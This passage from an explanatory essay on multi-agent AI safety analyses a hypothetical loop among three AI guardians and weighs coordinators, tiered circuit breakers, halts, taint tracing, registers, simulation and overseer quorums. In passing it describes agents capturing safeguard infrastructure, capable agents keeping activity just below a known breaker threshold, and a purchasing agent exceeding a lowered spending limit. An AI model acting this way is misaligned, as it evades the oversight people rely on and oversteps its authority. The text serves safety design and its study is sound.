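Even a coordinator no more intelligent than the guardians could notice that every silent laboratory was on a quarantined segment, if it had reports from all three. It could then tell the laboratory guardian to wait, which would end the loop in the first round.

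However, the coordinator would need the power to overrule a guardian to be sure of stopping the loop. Whoever controlled the coordinator could then turn off the world's protection against pandemics or cyberattacks, which brings back the main danger of a single protector.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledge a similar weakness in their plan. They expect that groups of AI agents may together reach human-level general ability before any single system does, and they propose that such agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with built-in safeguards. Some of those safeguards need central infrastructure. Powerful people or the agents themselves might capture it, then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons.

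Tomašev and colleagues also argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can record and slow the interactions between agents but can't easily follow the reasoning inside one AI. This would be only partly true of the guardians. The laboratory guardian received only silence from the network guardian, and the payments guardian affected the network guardian through billing programs that belonged to neither. Monitoring all messages among the three would have revealed only one link of the loop, the list of suspects.

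A weaker coordinator could avoid some of the danger. It might only publish what each guardian had blocked, locked or frozen, and leave the decisions to the guardians. Or it might be able to delay an action by ten minutes but not order one. Repeated delays would amount to a veto, so its designers would have to limit them to, say, one per action.

Shared rules can also replace some coordination. Reid and colleagues point out that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, yet it is routine, even without a global controller, because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a common framework. But aviation's rules cover situations that arise thousands of times a day, while guardians would need rules for emergencies that may never have happened before.

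### Why switching the guardians off is risky

If foresight and coordination failed, somebody could halt all the guardians. That would stop them from escalating but leave any real threat unopposed. A halt on an exchange keeps investors from trading for a while, but halting a pandemic guardian can let a pathogen keep spreading.

An attacker might trigger the halt on purpose. Suppose a circuit breaker stops all three guardians once the network guardian has quarantined 20 segments in a day. An attacker would only need to make eight segments look hostile, because the guardians' own reactions would cause the other 12 to be quarantined.

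Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact trigger secret and changing it, because capable agents could otherwise keep their activity just below a known limit. Secrecy would also make it harder for attackers to cause a halt deliberately, but it would make the guardians less predictable to one another. In the comparison of European trading venues described earlier, secret thresholds made no difference. A guardian that expected a halt might also rush to act before it, as traders do under the magnet effect.

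The designers would have to decide what a halt covers. If it blocks only new actions, the 20 segments stay quarantined and the laboratories stay silent, so the laboratory guardian has the same reason to act when the halt ends. If it reverses every action, it also releases any real suspects. If it stops the guardians from monitoring, nobody has the evidence needed to restart them safely.

A more selective halt would keep the monitoring going and block only actions based on evidence that came from another guardian's intervention. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, a technique that could help by labeling each piece of data with its origin and carrying the label through every later step. They suggest it for finding the source of malicious instructions that spread between agents. If alarms carried such labels, the laboratory guardian could still act on evidence from its working sensors,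 while alarms caused by a quarantine waited for a person. But the labels would be lost in some places, such as a billing program that retried a failed payment without recording that a guardian had caused the failure.

Chiodo and Müller argue that only one of the systems in a harmful interaction needs an effective shutoff. Their evidence is the booksellers' loop, which ended when one seller turned off its pricing software. Stopping any one of the three guardians would also break their loop, provided the other two did not react to the stop. But the laboratory guardian treats silence as a sign of concealment. If it applied that rule to a silent network guardian, the shutoff would cause a new alarm. Each guardian would need a secure way to announce that it had stopped, and the others would need a rule for what to do next.

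### Which proposals have been tried?

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers with several tiers. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions between agents or limit how often particularly active agents could act. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity in the whole system. Warning signs could include a rapid rise in transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. Activity would resume once analysts had worked out what had happened, classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Stopping an agent would also mean stopping any work it had passed to others.

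In the scenario, the mildest tier might limit the network guardian to four new quarantines an hour, which would slow the loop without keeping anyone from seeing a real attack. The most severe tier, a pause that exempts essential activity, suits guardians less well because they all do essential work, so the pause might not stop any of them.

Exchanges already use tiered circuit breakers. Wang and Saxena tested an automatic freeze in simulation. SIPRI reports that AI laboratories monitor their own agents and call in a person when an agent crosses certain thresholds. Tiered circuit breakers for agents with different owners seem to be mostly an idea so far. Tomašev and colleagues say many of their measures still need development before anyone can use them.

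Reid and colleagues' framework, published in August 2026, comes from Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, and was funded by the Australian government. It distinguishes agents that belong to one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules. The fewer rules the owners share, the fewer safeguards any one of them can apply. For unstable interactions between agents whose owners share rules, the framework recommends compulsory delays before agents' decisions take effect, monitoring of all the agents together, and tiered breakers. Delays would slow the loop in the scenario, but they could worsen the swings if the guardians were jointly correcting an error, as the battery stations were.

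Guardians run by rival states might well share no rules. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought together the operators who would have to carry out a joint halt across platforms. The legal protection for an operator who stops other people's systems is also unclear. The framework analyses these measures but does not test them.

SIPRI proposes neutral test environments where models from different companies could interact under secure conditions. It suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help coordinate them. Reid and colleagues mention several projects already under way to build environments where agents compete and collaborate, but they still list as an unsolved problem the creation of a shared arena that separate organisations can enter with their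 own agents.

Chiodo and Müller concentrate on disclosure. They want developers to be licensed and a public register to list who controls each of the most important automated systems, where it operates and how it behaves. They calculate that dealing with half of all systems covers three-quarters of the possible interactions. With ten guardians, registering five would leave only 10 of the 45 pairs with no registered member. But calculating a pair's loop gain would require both guardians to be registered, and only 10 pairs would meet that condition.

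They also want automatic shutoffs for systems that suddenly act much faster or on a larger scale than usual. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because a technician had failed to copy new code to a server. They suggest that limiting trades to $1 million a minute could have saved the company. A limit that low would probably also have stopped a large trading firm on a normal day. Guardians would have a similar problem, because a real emergency may require them to act unusually fast.

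Chiodo and Müller describe their paper as an early concept, and they found no comprehensive register of automated systems in 2025. Information-sharing between separately owned defences has at least been tried. Reid and colleagues report that 13 banks in a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, improved fraud detection by sharing suspicious patterns but not customer data. This is encouraging for guardians that need to explain their actions without revealing secrets, although the trial did not test whether the banks' defences would trigger one another.

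### What tests could reveal

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves mathematically that components which are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose one guardian can obtain the password to a hospital's ventilators but can't send them commands. Another can send commands to any machine whose password it has, but can't obtain this one. Neither can switch off the ventilators alone, but together they can. The proof has the same structure, in which two capabilities are harmless separately but anyone with both gains a forbidden third.

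Spera extends this to groups of any size. A group is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include all those required for at least one forbidden outcome. If a forbidden outcome requires three capabilities and each of three guardians has a different one, every pair will pass the check but the trio will fail it.

Security engineers have long known that harmless permissions can combine into a dangerous one, as Spera acknowledges. Spera adds a systematic way to check for such combinations. Of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6 per cent included a step that depended on two or more capabilities at once. This suggests that tasks often combine capabilities, but not that the combinations are often dangerous.

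The paper calls for some caution, partly because Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method. The paper also claims that deciding whether a given set of capabilities is a smallest dangerous set belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution. This appears to be wrong, because one can run the paper's own fast check on the whole set and then again with each member removed. This does not affect the central result, which a reader can verify by hand.

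However, the result covers capabilities and does not address feedback. In Spera's model, a system never loses a capability it has gained, so the list of capabilities grows until there is nothing left to add. The model does not include levels of alarm, strengths of response or delays. The three guardians in the scenario might pass Spera's check, because their owners allowed every action they took. A different group might fail the check without any risk of escalation. Designers would therefore need a separate test for feedback.

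The most direct test is to simulate the whole group. Reid and colleagues point out that the computation needed grows quickly, because each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations and the same starting point can lead to different results. If each of five guardians can be at one of four levels of alert, there are 1,024 combinations. Testers would need about 300 runs of each for a 95 per cent chance of finding a runaway that occurs 1 per cent of the time, or roughly 300,000 runs in total. Ten guardians would require more than 300 million. Testers could do fewer runs by concentrating on the situations that seem most dangerous, but they would then depend on their own guesses about where the danger lies.

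They would also have to decide what to include. If they simulated the three guardians but left out the suppliers' billing programs, the feedback loop would never form and the group would appear safe. The results would go out of date, since guardians may learn and their surroundings change. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the simulations regularly and tracking whether each agent's behaviour has drifted from its earlier baseline.

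Giving guardians authority in stages could reveal feedback that a simulation misses. A guardian might first only give advice, then take small, easily reversed actions, and gain more power if nothing goes wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations might evaluate an agent as they would an apprentice, by collecting evidence over time, though they note that an AI can't be held accountable as an apprentice can.

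The advice-only stage would give no information about escalation, because a guardian that takes no action cannot provoke the others. Later stages could also mislead testers. Suppose all three guardians at first act on only a quarter of their normal cases. Each link in the loop is then a quarter as strong, so the gain falls from 1.5 to 1.5 ÷ 64, or about 0.02, and testers might not notice the loop. If they restrict only the laboratory guardian, the gain is 0.375. They could measure that and calculate, as a warning, that restoring the guardian's full authority would multiply the gain by four, to 1.5. It is therefore better to give all but one guardian full authority and increase that one's powers gradually, although the others must already be safe together.

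Guardians would also have to check the current limits on their authority before every action. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with a $20,000 spending limit. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a purchase above the new one.

While the guardians were running, their owners could keep measuring how strongly they responded to one another. In the scenario, they would count how many laboratories each quarantine silenced, how many freezes followed, and how many new segments then looked hostile. No single agency would have all three numbers, so the owners would have to combine their records. Reid and colleagues propose shared logs that each participant signs electronically and that nobody can alter unnoticed.

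With those numbers, a breaker could trip on estimated loop gain instead of the amount of activity. This could reduce needless halts, because a large real attack may cause many quarantines without any feedback between guardians. The estimate would still be uncertain, since a spreading attack can also grow by a steady factor. Weak feedback would be the hardest to measure, as it was in Aldridge's market model.

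### Who would stop the guardians, and who could restart them?

Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies to have the power to investigate and intervene, with trained staff whom the system protects from manipulation and overload. How many of those bodies should have to agree to stop the guardians?

Suppose five overseers share the power to stop the guardians. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within ten minutes, and a 2 per cent chance each year of ordering a wrongful stop through error or capture. If any one of them can stop the guardians alone, a stop is almost always possible, but the chance of a wrongful one is about 10 per cent a year. If all five must agree, they can be reached in time in only 59 per cent of emergencies. If three must agree, the chance of reaching enough of them in time is 99 per cent, and the chance of a wrongful stop is less than one in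 10,000 a year.

These figures depend on the five bodies failing independently. One convincing false alarm might mislead all five, and one network failure might cut them all off. In the scenario, the network guardian could quarantine the segment that carried the order to stop, so the order would need a separate line that no guardian could block.

Restarting would require an agreed order, as it does for American futures and shares after a market-wide halt. The network guardian would first let sensor readings through. The laboratory guardian could then confirm that the laboratories were safe and unlock their equipment. The payments guardian would release accounts a few at a time, because a sudden backlog of payments might look like another attack. The network guardian would lift the remaining quarantines last.

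If every owner had to agree to a restart, the most cautious one could keep all the guardians off. If one body decided alone, whoever took control of it could leave the world unguarded indefinitely. The halt could instead expire after a set time unless three of the five bodies voted to renew it.

If the halt expired before anyone had found the cause, guardians at full strength could start the same loop again. To prevent this, each guardian could at first act on only half the cases it normally would. The loop gain would then be 1.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.19, so a new disturbance would soon die out. Protection against real threats would be weaker until the owners and outside investigators agreed to restore full authority.
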